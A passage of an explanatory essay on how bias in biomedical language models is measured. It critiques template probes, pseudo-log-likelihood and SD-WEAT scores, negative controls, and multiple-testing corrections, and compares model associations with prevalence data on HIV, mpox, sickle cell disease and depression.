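Identity words can be ambiguous too. In medical writing, "white" often describes blood cells or brain matter, and "straight" may describe a leg or a spine. This problem is worst in older word vectors, which represent a word the same way in every sentence, so "white" can end up near the names of blood diseases for reasons unrelated to race. The ambiguity also inflates keyword counts in training text. A sentence such as "The person who is straight has" makes the meaning clearer, at least for a model that uses the whole sentence. Replacing "straight" with "heterosexual" removes the ambiguity,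 but the more clinical word may itself make illness names more probable.

### Malaria for almost everyone

*Race, Gender, and Age Biases in Biomedical Masked Language Models* (Kim, Kim and Johnson, 2023) shows how much such choices can determine a result. The study compared BERT with BioBERT, which was trained on research articles, and with ClinicalBERT and Clinical-Longformer, which were trained on hospital notes. The researchers wrote ten templates, such as "___ is diagnosed with ___" and "___ suffers from ___". They filled the first blank with words for nine groups (two by age, two by gender and five by race), then added up each illness's scores across the templates for each group.

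BioBERT's top diagnosis was malaria for eight of the nine groups. For men, it was tuberculosis, with malaria second. ClinicalBERT's top diagnosis was pneumonia for every group except Asian people, for whom it was anxiety. Clinical-Longformer's was cancer for the age and gender groups and diabetes for all five racial groups.

Kim and colleagues soundly conclude that the choice of model determines the diagnosis. They also conclude that the models link illnesses with groups only weakly, but this does not follow, because the ranking of illnesses mostly reflects how common each illness name is in a model's training text. Malaria could be twice as probable for one group as for another and still rank first for both.

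The researchers also measured how much the lists of predicted illnesses overlapped between groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. For gender, the overlap was 0.909 in BioBERT and 0.71 in BERT. For race, it was 0.685 in BioBERT and 0.791 in BERT. From such figures, they conclude that the medical models are less biased than BERT on gender but more biased on race and age. The overlap score also stays the same when probabilities change, as long as the same words stay on the list.

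Word splitting limits these lists further. The models filled a single blank with a single token, so an illness whose name takes several tokens could never appear. Abbreviations could appear, but some are ambiguous. ClinicalBERT's second-ranked answer for African Americans was "MG", which may stand for myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease, or for milligrams. The top answers also include "MS", "MI" and "CA", which are abbreviations of both illnesses and US states. Some of the identity words are ambiguous too, since the study used "a junior" for a young person and "a senior" for an old one, but both can mean a student in American English.

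### Two scores, opposite answers

Kim and colleagues then tested two patterns that earlier research had found among American doctors. Doctors thought coronary artery disease was less likely in women and younger people, and were less likely to refer women and African Americans for cardiac catheterisation, a procedure for examining and treating the heart. The researchers scored sentences such as "She has coronary artery disease" in two ways.

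One score hides the identity word and measures its probability given the rest of the sentence. The other, taken from *CrowS-Pairs*, is a form of pseudo-log-likelihood. For a sentence S with tokens w₁ to wₙ, the full pseudo-log-likelihood is

PLL(S) = log P(w₁ | all other tokens) + … + log P(wₙ | all other tokens)

The *CrowS-Pairs* version leaves the identity word visible throughout and adds up only the terms for the words that both sentences in a pair share. In the example, it hides "has", "coronary", "artery" and "disease" one at a time. It therefore measures how well the model predicts the shared words when the identity word is visible, whereas the first score measures how well the model predicts the identity word from the rest of the sentence.

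| Sentence about | Group | Probability of identity word | Pseudo-log-likelihood of the other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease | Women | 0.0000858 | −65.07 |
| | Men | 0.0000608 | −64.08 |
| | Young | 0.00000729 | −74.70 |
| | Old | 0.00000419 | −68.80 |
| Cardiac catheterisation | Women | 0.00000414 | −80.63 |
| | Men | 0.00000962 | −80.86 |
| | White | 0.0000000907 | −89.21 |
| | African American | 0.0000000250 | −87.82 |

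The two scores disagree in all four comparisons. Under the pseudo-log-likelihood, the models match the doctors' assumptions about who has heart disease but not the pattern in who gets the procedure. The probability of the identity word gives the opposite result on both. A researcher who used only one score would therefore have reached a conclusion that depended on which one they chose.

Differences in how common the identity words are cannot explain the results for gender, even though the first score does not correct for them. The words for women are 1.4 times as probable as those for men in the sentences about the disease, but only 0.43 times as probable in those about the procedure. The double difference, which should remove most of any general preference for "he" or "she", is +1.19 for the first score and −1.23 for the second, so the two scores still disagree.

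The test's design could also explain the results. Half of the templates are negative, such as "___ does not have coronary artery disease", and Kim and colleagues report only one figure per group. A high figure could therefore mean that the models associate the group with having the disease or with not having it. "White American" and "African American" each take more than one token, and the researchers do not explain how they scored them in a single blank.

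The pseudo-log-likelihood is computed by hiding one token at a time. When "artery" is hidden, "coronary" and "disease" remain visible and make it easy to guess, whoever the sentence is about. Kauf and Ivanova found the same problem inside single words. BERT splits "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir", and each piece is easy to guess from the other two, so the score greatly overstates the probability of a rare word. They solve this by hiding the remaining pieces of the word as well, which raised the accuracy of the smaller RoBERTa from 85.4% to 86.7% on a large set of grammar tests. This would not help with "coronary artery disease", because it is three separate words and a researcher would have to hide all of them.

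Kim and colleagues take the conflict as a reason to use more than one measure, and they warn that different prompts could change their results. Using more than one measure is good advice, but here the second measure only revealed the conflict and could not show which score to believe. Given these problems, neither score is good evidence of what the models have learned.

### When templates and scores agree

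If a probe gives the same result in 20 different sentences and with every reasonable way of scoring, an accident of wording is an unlikely explanation. Gan and colleagues estimated how much varying the templates helps when the number of answers is fixed at 200 per model. The typical error, measured against the average over all 360 templates in their comparison, was 10.6 percentage points with a single template and 1.9 with answers drawn at random from the whole set.

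But averaging removes only the errors that differ between templates. If the errors that all templates share have a standard deviation of s, and those specific to each template have one of t, the average over n independent templates has a standard error of

√(s² + t²/n)

With s = 0.5 and t = 1.0, going from one template to 25 reduces the error from 1.12 to 0.54, but adding more templates can't bring it below 0.5.

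Different wordings of a prompt may share an error that comes from the type of question. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) asked models either about one group at a time ("Should the school hire Mary?") or to choose between two ("Mary or James?"). On one set of gender stereotypes, Llama 3.1 70B had a bias of 0.13 when asked about one group and 0.75 when choosing between two, on a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 a complete one. The researchers also tried 54 wordings of the prompts on some of the models. Telling a model to reason step by step made its choices between two groups more consistent across wordings, but also more biased. Results could therefore agree closely across the 54 wordings of one type of question without showing how a model would answer the other type.

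Without correction for prior probabilities, a score that predicts the group and one that predicts the illness can disagree even in a perfect model. Disagreement between the scores therefore does not prove that a model has learned nothing.

For the audit, the most important source of shared error would be the rarity of the identity words, because every new sentence about genderfluid people would still contain "genderfluid" or another rare term.

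## Control words and findings due to chance

Averaging over many sentences cannot remove an error that all of them share. A researcher can measure such an error with a negative control, which is a comparison where no real link should exist. The probe's score on that comparison is its noise level, and the score for an identity word has to differ clearly from that level.

Suppose, with invented figures, that "anxiety" scores 1.4 after "transgender", compared with "a man". The researcher repeats the probe with 40 adjectives unrelated to gender or health, and their scores average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The probe evidently links almost any adjective with anxiety, and "transgender" is only (1.4 − 1.0) / 0.3 = 1.3 standard deviations above the average. If four of the 40 adjectives score at least 1.4, the p-value is (4 + 1) / (40 + 1) = 0.12, where the added 1 counts "transgender"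 itself. The score of 1.4 is therefore weak evidence of a link with transgender people, even though it looked like a fourfold increase in probability.

### Medical benchmarks with built-in controls

*Benchmarking bias in embeddings of healthcare AI models* (Gray and Wu, 2025) includes controls of this kind in a set of medical tests. It examines the word vectors of GloVe, BERT, GPT-2, the biomedical models BioBERT and BioGPT, and LegalBERT, which was trained on laws, court cases and contracts.

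Each benchmark has two lists of medical terms and a set of words for people. Four benchmarks use gender words such as "male" and "woman":

- Conditions with a sex ratio of at least 99:1, six for each sex, such as prostate cancer and ovarian cancer.
- Conditions with a ratio of at least 3:1, 11 for each sex. This list adds conditions such as colour blindness and osteoporosis to the first.
- Conditions with a ratio of at most 1.25:1, in two lists of five, such as meningitis and cellulitis. This is a negative control.
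- Drug reactions that patients of one sex report more often, ten for each sex.

Another control pairs the 99:1 conditions with words for Black, Hispanic and white people, because ethnic words should not separate men's conditions from women's. Of the remaining two benchmarks, one covers hereditary diseases of Finnish and Ashkenazi Jewish people, and the other covers conditions that affect Black and Hispanic Americans to different degrees.

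The score is a variant of the WEAT called SD-WEAT, which Gray and colleagues had introduced a year earlier. It pools all the words for people, for instance the 16 gender words, draws four at random and splits them into two pairs. It then computes the WEAT effect size d for the two lists of conditions, and repeats the process 100 times:

SD-WEAT = standard deviation of d₁, d₂, …, d₁₀₀

Some draws put male words on one side and female words on the other, in either order. If gender words separate the conditions, d ranges from large positive to large negative values, so its average is near zero but its standard deviation is high. The method does not require two opposed groups, so a single test can cover three ethnic groups. But the standard deviation does not show the direction of an association, so a model that linked prostate cancer with women would score as high as one that linked it with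 men.

The p-value comes from a further negative control, 10,000 draws of four random words from GloVe's dictionary. These form 100 groups of 100, and each group gives one standard deviation. With μ as the mean of those 100 values and σ as their standard deviation,

z = (SD-WEAT − μ) / σ

A low p-value means that the gender or ethnic words separate the conditions more than random words do. The table gives each score with its p-value in brackets, and bold marks p < 0.05:

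| Benchmark | GloVe | BERT | LegalBERT | BioBERT | GPT-2 | BioGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99:1 | **0.900 (0.006)** | 0.537 (0.188) | **0.400 (0.005)** | **0.727 (0.003)** | **0.449 (<0.001)** | **0.912 (<0.001)** |
| 3:1 | **0.833 (<0.001)** | **0.555 (<0.001)** | 0.200 (0.700) | **0.608 (<0.001)** | 0.248 (0.359) | **0.596 (<0.001)** |
| 1.25:1 (control) | 0.553 (0.441) | 0.938 (0.113) | 0.749 (0.146) | 0.558 (0.956) | 0.588 (0.934) | **0.447 (0.012)** |
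| Drug reactions | 0.255 (0.999) | 0.264 (0.968) | 0.675 (0.116) | 0.603 (0.094) | **0.477 (0.042)** | 0.341 (0.999) |
| Finnish and Jewish diseases | 0.659 (0.287) | 0.343 (0.112) | **0.348 (<0.001)** | **0.844 (0.004)** | 0.626 (0.734) | 0.647 (0.662) |
| Race-linked conditions | 0.556 (0.998) | 0.637 (0.284) | **0.663 (<0.001)** | **0.868 (<0.001)** | 0.421 (0.999) | 0.823 (0.190) |
| 99:1 with ethnic words (control) | 0.563 (0.888) | **0.700 (<0.001)** | 0.302 (0.954) | 0.652 (0.339) | 0.394 (0.427) | 0.466 (0.999) |

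BERT has the highest score in the table, 0.938, on the conditions that have almost no sex difference. This would look like the strongest gender bias of all if there were no random words to compare it with, but the comparison shows that it is not significant. LegalBERT's lower score of 0.348 for the hereditary diseases is significant.

GloVe, LegalBERT, BioBERT and GPT-2 passed both controls, as neither control gave a significant score. BioGPT failed the control with gender-neutral conditions, and BERT failed the one with ethnic words. Of the four models that passed, only GloVe and BioBERT also gave significant scores on both lists of sex-linked conditions. BERT gave a significant score on the 3:1 list but not on the 99:1 list, which is also odd because the 99:1 list ought to be easier.

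The control with ethnic words also helps to interpret the race benchmark, which uses the same words. BioBERT and LegalBERT have significant scores on that benchmark, but ethnic words do not separate men's conditions from women's in either model. The race scores are therefore probably not due to a general tendency of ethnic words to split any two lists of illnesses.

Gray and Wu suggest that BERT failed because it did not understand the terms. They then ran ordinary WEATs for each pair of ethnic groups in GloVe and the three BERT models, and none was significant. The largest effect was 0.822, for Black against Hispanic words in BERT (p = 0.084). These results are only modestly reassuring, because with 12 conditions even a large effect can miss significance. The control also includes at least one real link, since prostate cancer is considerably more common among Black men than white men in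 the United States.

The p-values are somewhat suspect. Of the 42 in the table, 16 are below 0.05 and eight are above 0.95, whereas chance would put about two at each end. Real links can explain the low ones but not the high ones. In the earlier paper, 19 of 40 were above 0.95. A likely reason is that each control group draws up to 400 different words from a whole dictionary, so the groups give similar results, while the gender score depends on just 16 words. A fairer test would draw many random lists of 16 words and compute an SD-WEAT for each. Those scores would vary more, so extreme p-values would be rarer at both ends. BERT's failure may therefore be less serious than "p < 0.001" suggests, and a pass at p = 0.999 is not especially reassuring.

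### Unrelated words and matched words

Gray and Wu also added 16 objects, including "rock", "bicycle" and "laptop", to the gender words. They ran 500 tests and, for each word, averaged the effect sizes of the tests that included it. In BioBERT, "woman", "she" and "her" had the highest averages for the female conditions. These averages show the direction of the association, which SD-WEAT loses, and that the model links these conditions more closely with women than with rocks or bicycles.

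"Book" stood out for the gender-neutral conditions, while the gender words did not. Gray and Wu suggest that one of the conditions often appears in book titles or near the word "book". That is possible, but if each test drew four words as before, each word's average comes from only about 31 tests per list of conditions. With 32 words, one was likely to stand out by chance.

A control word like "rock" is unrelated to gender, but unlike "woman", it also doesn't refer to people. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, therefore used two control lists, one of neutral words and one of harmless words for human attributes. Words about human activity may lie closer to words for people even without any bias. In their data, the words nearest to "priest" were harmless human attributes rather than religious stereotypes. A researcher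 who used only neutral words as controls could mistake that closeness for bias.

A control word with an unrelated meaning shows how the probe scores an arbitrary word. A matched control also shares the features that could produce the score by themselves, above all frequency, number of tokens and grammar. In an invented example, "parasitic worm infections" scores −2.0 after "genderqueer", "bicycles" scores −0.3, and an equally rare disease name with the same number of tokens scores −1.9. Compared with "bicycles", the phrase seems strongly negatively linked to the group. The matched name shows that nearly all of this apparent link comes from the phrase being a rare medical term.

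The random words used in SD-WEAT are not matched in frequency to the words being tested. GloVe's vocabulary has 2.2 million entries, most of them far rarer than "he" or "woman". Frequency alone can move GloVe vectors closer together or further apart, so a significant result does not rule out a frequency effect.

### The bank robber sentence

Brandsen and colleagues (2024), in *Prevalence of bias against neurodivergence-related terms in artificial intelligence language models*, tested 11 models that turn text into vectors. They found generally strong links between words for neurodivergent conditions, such as autism and ADHD, and words for danger, disease and badness. Words for autism were, on average, negatively associated with honesty, which the researchers consider a common strength of autistic people. When they compared whole sentences, "I have autism" and "I have epilepsy" had stronger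 negative associations than control sentences such as "I am a bank robber".

The bank robber statement shows that not every first-person statement scores this badly, and it gives readers a sense of scale. It is not a negative control, because robbery is expected to be associated with badness. Hardly any text treats autism as worse than armed robbery, so the robber should have scored worse. The test ranked autism as worse, so it may be measuring something other than disapproval.

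Medical vocabulary is the obvious possible explanation. "Autism" and "epilepsy" name diagnoses, and the negative words in the study include words for disease. A model can learn to associate the two from medical texts without learning a negative stereotype about people. The sentences also differ in grammar ("I have" against "I am a"). "I have hay fever" would be a better control because it shares the grammar and the medical subject but carries little stigma. "I have freckles" would share only the grammar. If hay fever scored as badly as autism, the result would reflect illness words in general, though the finding on honesty would still need an explanation.

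*Artificial Intelligence in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, a systematic review, cites the study as evidence that language models associate neurodivergence with negative stereotypes, but the bank robber sentence gives that conclusion little support.

*Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026) collected 345,000 answers from six models to requests for advice, with and without a mention that the user was autistic. When the request mentioned autism, the models disproportionately recommended avoiding social events, confrontations, new experiences and romantic relationships. The same kind of request without the disclosure serves as the baseline, so a general tendency to give cautious advice cannot explain the difference. Adding a request that mentions hay fever would show whether the models become more cautious after any health disclosure.

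### Noise among 10,560 scores

Control words show how far noise can move a single score. When a study computes thousands of scores, readers notice the largest ones, which may be large partly because of noise.

The audit by Hafner and colleagues produced 10,560 scores. If no real links existed and the researchers had tested each score at the 5% level, about 528 scores, or 33 per model, would have passed by chance. "Chance" here means accidents of the training text and of the researchers' choice of sentence, not variation between runs.

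Each of the audit's 96 lists shows only the three highest-scoring and three lowest-scoring illnesses, so the audit displays 576 scores selected for being extreme. Even in a set of 110 scores made up entirely of normally distributed noise, the lowest would lie about 2.5 standard deviations below the average.

Agreement between the lists is weaker evidence than it seems, because all six scores for an illness share the reference phrase "a man", and an error there affects every list. Suppose again that the scores were pure noise, of equal size after every phrase. By a rough calculation, the shared reference would cause some illness to appear among the three lowest for at least four of the five transgender and gender-diverse words in about one model in five, or about three of the 16. If each identity word had its own reference phrase, this would happen in about one model in 3,000.

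The actual results for coronavirus in GPT-2 XL (last in all six lists) and worm infections in Mixtral (last in four) are somewhat stronger than that. Still, the calculation shows that appearing repeatedly at the bottom of the lists does not prove a learned link.

Choosing illnesses after seeing the lists makes the problem worse. Coronavirus and worm infections are striking because they have no plausible connection with gender. But any of the 110 illnesses could have appeared at either end of any model's list, and many would have seemed just as striking. Anaemia might have suggested a stereotype of weakness, and syphilis one of promiscuity. A p-value computed for the chosen illness alone does not account for the others that would have drawn the same attention.

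### Permutation tests and corrections

A permutation test shuffles the labels to measure how often chance produces a difference at least as large as the observed one. Suppose three mental illnesses score 1.2, 0.8 and 0.5 for an identity word, while three physical illnesses score 0.6, −0.1 and −0.4. The averages differ by 0.8. If the labels made no difference, any three of the six scores would be equally likely to belong to the mental illnesses. There are 20 ways to choose three scores from six, and only two give a difference of at least 0.8: the actual choice and the one that replaces 0.5 with 0.6. The p-value is 2/20 = 0.10.

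The WEAT uses the same kind of test. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak argue that it creates false confidence because it treats averages as single observations. They simulated two groups of eight words with no bias and report that about 38% of 10,000 samples gave an effect size at least as extreme as their example of 1.27. This figure is hard to reconcile with the simulation they describe, in which chance should produce such an effect less than 1% of the time. Their advice to examine the individual distances as well as the final score does not depend on the 38% figure.

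One illness and one identity word give only one score, so there is nothing to shuffle. Control adjectives can replace the shuffling, as in the anxiety example at the start of this section. With N adjectives, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(N + 1), so 40 adjectives cannot give a p-value below 0.024.

When a study runs many tests, it also has to correct for their number. The strictest common method, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is milder. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its rank, divided by the number of tests and multiplied by 0.05. Here are the five smallest of ten invented p-values:

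| Rank | p-value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.041 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.025 |

All five p-values are below 0.05. The Benjamini–Hochberg method finds the last row in which the p-value does not exceed the threshold, which is the third, and keeps every result down to that row. This includes the second result, although its p-value is slightly above its own threshold. The Bonferroni correction would keep only the first. If the tests are independent, at most 5% of the results that the Benjamini–Hochberg method keeps should be false on average.

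The method keeps 15 of the 16 significant results when applied to Gray and Wu's 42 p-values. It drops GPT-2's score for drug reactions (p = 0.042), which Gray and Wu had already attributed to noise because BioGPT showed nothing similar. Both failed controls remain significant after the correction, which accounts for the number of tests but cannot fix p-values that come from an unsuitable comparison.

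With the audit's 660 scores per model, a single real link would need a p-value of about 0.00008 to remain significant after correction by either method. Reaching that p-value would require more than 13,000 control adjectives.

### Testing discoveries on fresh data

Researchers can avoid this problem by using one set of data to find candidates and another to test them. Some searches for unknown biases also correct for the search itself. In *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018) sorted first names into 12 groups and 30,000 common words into 64 categories. In each category, their algorithm picked the three words most closely associated with each group of names.

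Words picked this way will score high even in random data. The researchers therefore applied 10,000 random rotations to the name vectors, which destroyed any relation between names and words, and picked the words again after each rotation. After a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, 235, 160 and 442 of the 768 possible associations remained significant in the three sets of word vectors.

As a check independent of the vectors, crowd workers matched sets of words with groups of names according to society's stereotypes. Their most common choice agreed with the algorithm 65% of the time. They had about eight options on average, so guessing would have produced about 12% agreement. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for most of the associations tested. But the rotations also destroy relations that stem from word frequency, so a significant result could still be an artefact.

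Pan, Raj and Zhu (2026), in *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*, searched for associations in stories instead of vectors. Three models wrote stories of up to ten sentences about one or two characters in one of 87 places, such as a school. Another model listed each character's main traits. For each trait and each of ten types of place, the researchers used a chi-squared test to check whether the trait's frequency differed between groups by more than chance would explain. With two characters per story, the smallest model produced 277 associations for women, 167 for men, and between 590 and 832 for each racial or religious group.

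These numbers are difficult to interpret because Pan and colleagues accept any test with p < 0.05 and do not describe a correction for the number of tests. If they had tested 888 traits in each of the ten types of place, chance alone would have produced all 444 gender associations.

Their definition also counts some traits several times. A trait belongs to a group if the test is significant and the trait is more common in that group than in the group where it is rarest, so with four racial groups, one trait can count as three associations. For example, being anxious in legal settings is among the strongest results for both white and Asian characters.

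The number of stories also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The 8,700 stories for gender use only five male and five female descriptors, such as "John", in what appear to be five fixed pairs. If the model tends to portray characters with one of these names as nervous, hundreds of stories will repeat the pattern, and it will appear in the test as an effect of gender. A permutation test that swapped the genders within pairs would have only 2⁵ = 32 arrangements, so its p-value could not fall below about 0.03.

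Pan and colleagues checked the trait extraction by hand in a sample of 50 stories and found that 93% of the extracted traits were correct. This shows that the traits are in the stories, but not that the difference between groups would recur. They also found some similar patterns across the three models. But the number of gender associations rose from 444 to 853 when the prompt asked for stories about difficulties and conflict, so the count depends heavily on the prompt.

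The researchers could check the results on fresh data by generating new stories with new names and testing only the 444 gender associations, each in its original direction and type of place. If all of them were noise, about 22 would pass a 5% test again. If 300 passed, most of those would be real differences in how the model writes about men and women. Splitting the existing stories in half would also work if the halves used different names.

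Like those 444 associations, the audit's two infections can now be named before testing, although they were found by searching thousands of scores. A new study could measure only coronavirus in GPT-2 XL and worm infections in Mixtral, using new sentences with matched control adjectives and a reference phrase other than "a man". It would then have to correct for two illnesses instead of 110. New sentences would not remove chance patterns in the training text, so a stronger test would repeat the measurement in models trained on different text.

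## What counts as existing medical knowledge

If a link between a group and an illness remains after every control, the model has clearly learned it. Whether the link is a stereotype then depends on who actually has the illness, a question that researchers who build bias probes tend to leave to others. Xie and colleagues count sickle cell anaemia as a stereotypical illness for African Americans and HIV as one for LGBTQ+ people. They acknowledge that some such associations are "medically necessary", but leave it to medical professionals to say which. Gray and Wu also ask healthcare professionals to decide which links are desirable. Hafner and colleagues did not compare their scores with medical evidence.

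The omission matters because some of these illnesses are more common in the groups concerned. Sickle cell disease is far more common among Black Americans than among other Americans, so a model that has learned this fact can score as more biased than one that has learned nothing about the disease.

### Risk within a group and share of patients

"Who has the illness" can refer to two different figures. One is the risk within a group, meaning the share of its members who are ill. The other is the group's share of all patients. Suppose 1% of people belong to a group in which 10% have an illness, and 5% of everyone else has it. With p for the group's share of the population, r₁ for its rate and r₀ for everyone else's, its share of patients is

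p × r₁ / [p × r₁ + (1 − p) × r₀] = 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.0495) ≈ 2%

Members of the group are twice as likely as others to be ill, yet about 98% of patients do not belong to it.

Mpox, formerly called monkeypox, is a real example. Blackburn, Roth and colleagues (2022) counted 466 US cases in transgender and gender-diverse adults between May and November 2022 (*Epidemiologic and Clinical Features of Mpox in Transgender and Gender-Diverse Adults*). These made up 1.7% of adult cases, while the group made up an estimated 0.5% of adults. Dividing the odds for 1.7% by the odds for 0.5% gives a relative risk of about 3.4. This result depends heavily on the population estimate, and would fall to 1.7 if the group were 1% of adults.

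Sickle cell disease shows the opposite pattern. According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), more than 90% of US patients are Black, but the disease occurs in only about 1 in 365 Black births.

The template "The person who is transgender has …" corresponds to risk, and "The person who has mpox is …" corresponds to the share of patients. If a model's probabilities matched the mpox figures perfectly, "mpox" would score log 3.4 = +1.2 on the first template for transgender and gender-diverse people compared with everyone else, which suggests a positive link. On the second template, the group would score log(0.017 / 0.983) = −4.1 because it is so small, which suggests a strong negative link. Subtracting the prior for the group, log(0.005 / 0.995) = −5.3, brings the second score to +1.2 as well.

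Neither template is explicitly a request for a medical fact. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) divide bias tests into descriptive tests, about what is true; normative tests, about what ought to happen; and correlation tests, which don't specify which of these is meant. The audit's template is a correlation test, since the same words could begin a medical report or a novel. Wang and colleagues consider such tests useful for finding things to investigate, but too vague to show whether a model should treat two groups differently.

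### Five standards of evidence

The most direct standard for risk is a prevalence survey in which randomly chosen people all answer the same questions. Its result applies to one place and time, and the sample must include enough members of the group being studied.

A biological mechanism can explain a health difference between groups and sometimes predict one that nobody has measured. People who inherit one copy of the sickle cell gene are less likely to develop severe malaria, so the gene became common where malaria was common. But a mechanism rarely shows how large a difference is, and many health differences have social causes.

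Clinical guidelines are a poor source on which groups have a disease, because they are written to direct care and can leave out real group differences. Sickle cell anaemia, for example, is more common in Black people. But when an expert panel recommended yearly ultrasound scans in 2014 for children with the disease, who have a high risk of stroke, the advice depended on the diagnosis and not on race. US states also screen all newborns for it, since testing only Black babies would miss some patients.

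Expert judgement is better suited to individual cases. The grading instructions of *HealMed* (2026), a multilingual test of medical answers, penalise both stereotyped claims and advice that is unsafe for a patient because of age, pregnancy, ethnicity or another relevant factor. But experts have stereotypes too. Xie and colleagues cite research showing that physicians implicitly associate African Americans with obesity and hypertension, and that some healthcare providers still regard transgender people as mentally ill. Such stereotypes among medical professionals helped to inspire their test, yet they leave the decision to medical professionals.

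Automated judgement doesn't settle whether a link between a group and a disease is medically sound. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports 3,128 automatic flags for possible stereotypes in models' clinical answers, 514 of which concerned such a link. No clinician confirmed the flags, so it is unclear how many of the 514 links were sound.

The published literature is the broadest source of medical knowledge, but it contains stereotypes as well as findings. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) argues that textbooks and teaching cases disproportionately present mood and anxiety disorders as women's illnesses. Models learn from the same texts, so a model's agreement with the literature does not independently confirm that an association is real.

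Official figures also change. An older CDC page, *Data & Statistics*, put sickle cell disease at 1 in 500 Black births, and the current figure is 1 in 365. A model that repeats the older figure is out of date, but it has not learned a stereotype.

### When an illness counts as unrelated to a group

A negative control requires an illness that has no link with the group, and researchers define "no link" differently. Gray and Wu searched the web for each condition's rates in men and women and accepted those with a ratio of at most 1.25:1. In one of their descriptive tests, on religion, Wang and colleagues treat two countries as roughly equal if their shares of Christians are within 5% of each other.

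Comparing rates by ratio and by difference can lead to opposite conclusions. Sickle cell disease occurs in about 1 in 365 Black births and 1 in 16,300 Hispanic births in the United States. The ratio is about 45 to 1, but the difference is less than 0.3 percentage points, so a five-point threshold would classify the disease as unrelated to ethnicity. An illness that affected 60% of one group and 50% of another would count as unrelated under the ratio test, despite a gap of ten points. The ratio is more informative for rare illnesses, and the audit's scores are also logarithms of ratios.

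Xie and colleagues chose their comparison illnesses by reputation rather than prevalence. For example, their comparison list for LGBTQ+ people includes osteoporosis, although doctors monitor some transgender patients for it because sex hormones affect bone density.

### HIV and gay men

In 2024, sexual contact between men accounted for 65% of US HIV diagnoses (25,129 of 38,793), according to CDC's *HIV Diagnoses, Deaths, and Prevalence* (2026). The CDC does not publish the rate of diagnosis among these men because the Census Bureau does not supply the size of the group. Their rate is still clearly higher than the national rate, which was 13.3 per 100,000 people aged 13 and over. It would be about 500 per 100,000 if the group had 5 million members, and about 250 if it had 10 million.

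The share of new HIV infections attributed to gay and bisexual men depends on what one counts. CDC's *Fast Facts* gives 71% for 2022. This estimate covers both diagnosed and undiagnosed infections, and it includes men who also inject drugs.

A link between HIV and gay men is therefore accurate for the United States, but not everywhere. Women and girls make up just over half of all people living with HIV worldwide, according to a United Nations figure reported by POZ, a magazine about HIV. Even in the United States, a program that associated HIV only with gay men could miss other patients, such as Black women. Their diagnosis rate in 2024 was 21.6 per 100,000, the same as the rate for men overall and 12 times the rate for white women.

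In a test by Xie and colleagues, a model chooses between HIV and pneumonia for a gay patient. The correct answer depends on how common each illness is among gay men, which we can't determine just from knowing that gay men have a higher risk of HIV than other people.

### Depression among transgender people

In the survey behind *Mental Disorders and Suicidality in Transgender and Gender-Diverse People*, 63.7% of transgender and gender-diverse respondents had experienced depression at some point in their lives, compared with 13.7% of cisgender respondents. Only 52 of the 9,861 respondents were transgender or gender-diverse, so the 95% confidence interval for their rate is wide, from 46.6% to 78.0%. They were also much younger than the cisgender respondents, with an average age of 29 compared with 48. Adjusting for such differences reduced the ratio between the two groups' rates from 4.6 to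 2.8.

*The interaction of adverse childhood experiences, sex, and transgender identity* also found more depression among 519 transgender adults in a US survey than among cisgender adults. *Socio-Demographic and Health Data of Adolescents Identifying as Transgender or Gender Diverse* found clearly higher depression scores among 44 transgender or gender-diverse adolescents in Bradford, England, than among 3,155 cisgender ones.

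A model that links "transgender" with "depression" has not necessarily learned anything false, but it may exaggerate the link. If its probabilities followed the survey, "depression" would score about log 4.6 = 1.5 for transgender people compared with cisgender people, or 1.0 after adjustment. These scores are only a rough guide to what a model should predict, but a score of 4 would be hard to defend.

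The audit's main finding also covers much more than depression. Its 40 mental illnesses include kleptomania and pyromania, and evidence about depression does not justify a link with those. The survey found no difference in alcohol use disorder. The audit's general association with mental illness could therefore combine accurate links with exaggerated and unsupported ones. Separating them would require prevalence figures for each illness among transgender people, and many of those figures probably do not exist.

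Survey figures also don't show causes. In the US survey, transgender adults were more likely than others to report every kind of childhood adversity covered. *Child Maltreatment, Mental Health Disorders, and Health Risk Behaviors* cites a review that attributes the higher risk of mental illness in transgender and gender-diverse young people partly to bullying and abuse over their gender identity. A statement that transgender people are "prone to depression" would fit the figures, but a reader could easily take it to mean that being transgender is itself the illness.

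### Coronavirus and missing data

Recorded prevalence depends on who gets tested. Suppose 10% of each of two groups catch a virus, but 60% of the infected people in one group take a test and only 30% in the other. Even with a perfect test, the records will show rates of 6% and 3%. *Lack of sex- and gender-disaggregated data in diagnostics* describes a possible example from a Dutch study. Among healthcare workers, women's odds of a COVID-19 diagnosis were 0.54 times men's, and their odds of being tested were 0.53 times men's. Less testing could explain the whole gap in diagnoses.

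Keeling (2023), in *Algorithmic Bias, Generalist Models, and Clinical Medicine*, lists other ways records can mislead. Screening tools for dementia are less reliable for racial minorities in the United States, and immigrants often receive care from several institutions, so long-term health records tend to omit them. Records can also make a condition look more common in a group than it is. If a transgender person has to see a psychiatrist before receiving hormone treatment, doctors have more opportunities to diagnose depression than in someone who never sees a psychiatrist.

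Data on ethnicity and COVID-19 are comparatively plentiful. Early in the pandemic, several ethnic minorities in Britain and the United States had higher infection rates than white people. Crowded housing and jobs that could not be done from home explain much of this gap. The gap also changed over time, so a link between ethnicity and infection that was accurate in 2020 was not necessarily accurate in 2022.

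Data on gender identity are much scarcer. Wozniak, Nixon and Marston (2020), in *Involvement of Cisgender and Transgender Individuals in Studies*, complained that COVID-19 statistics left transgender people out. *Methodology of Natsal-COVID Wave 1* describes a British survey of sexual health during the pandemic that had only 61 trans participants. The survey's figures for men and women include trans men and trans women, so they cannot show whether trans participants differed from others.

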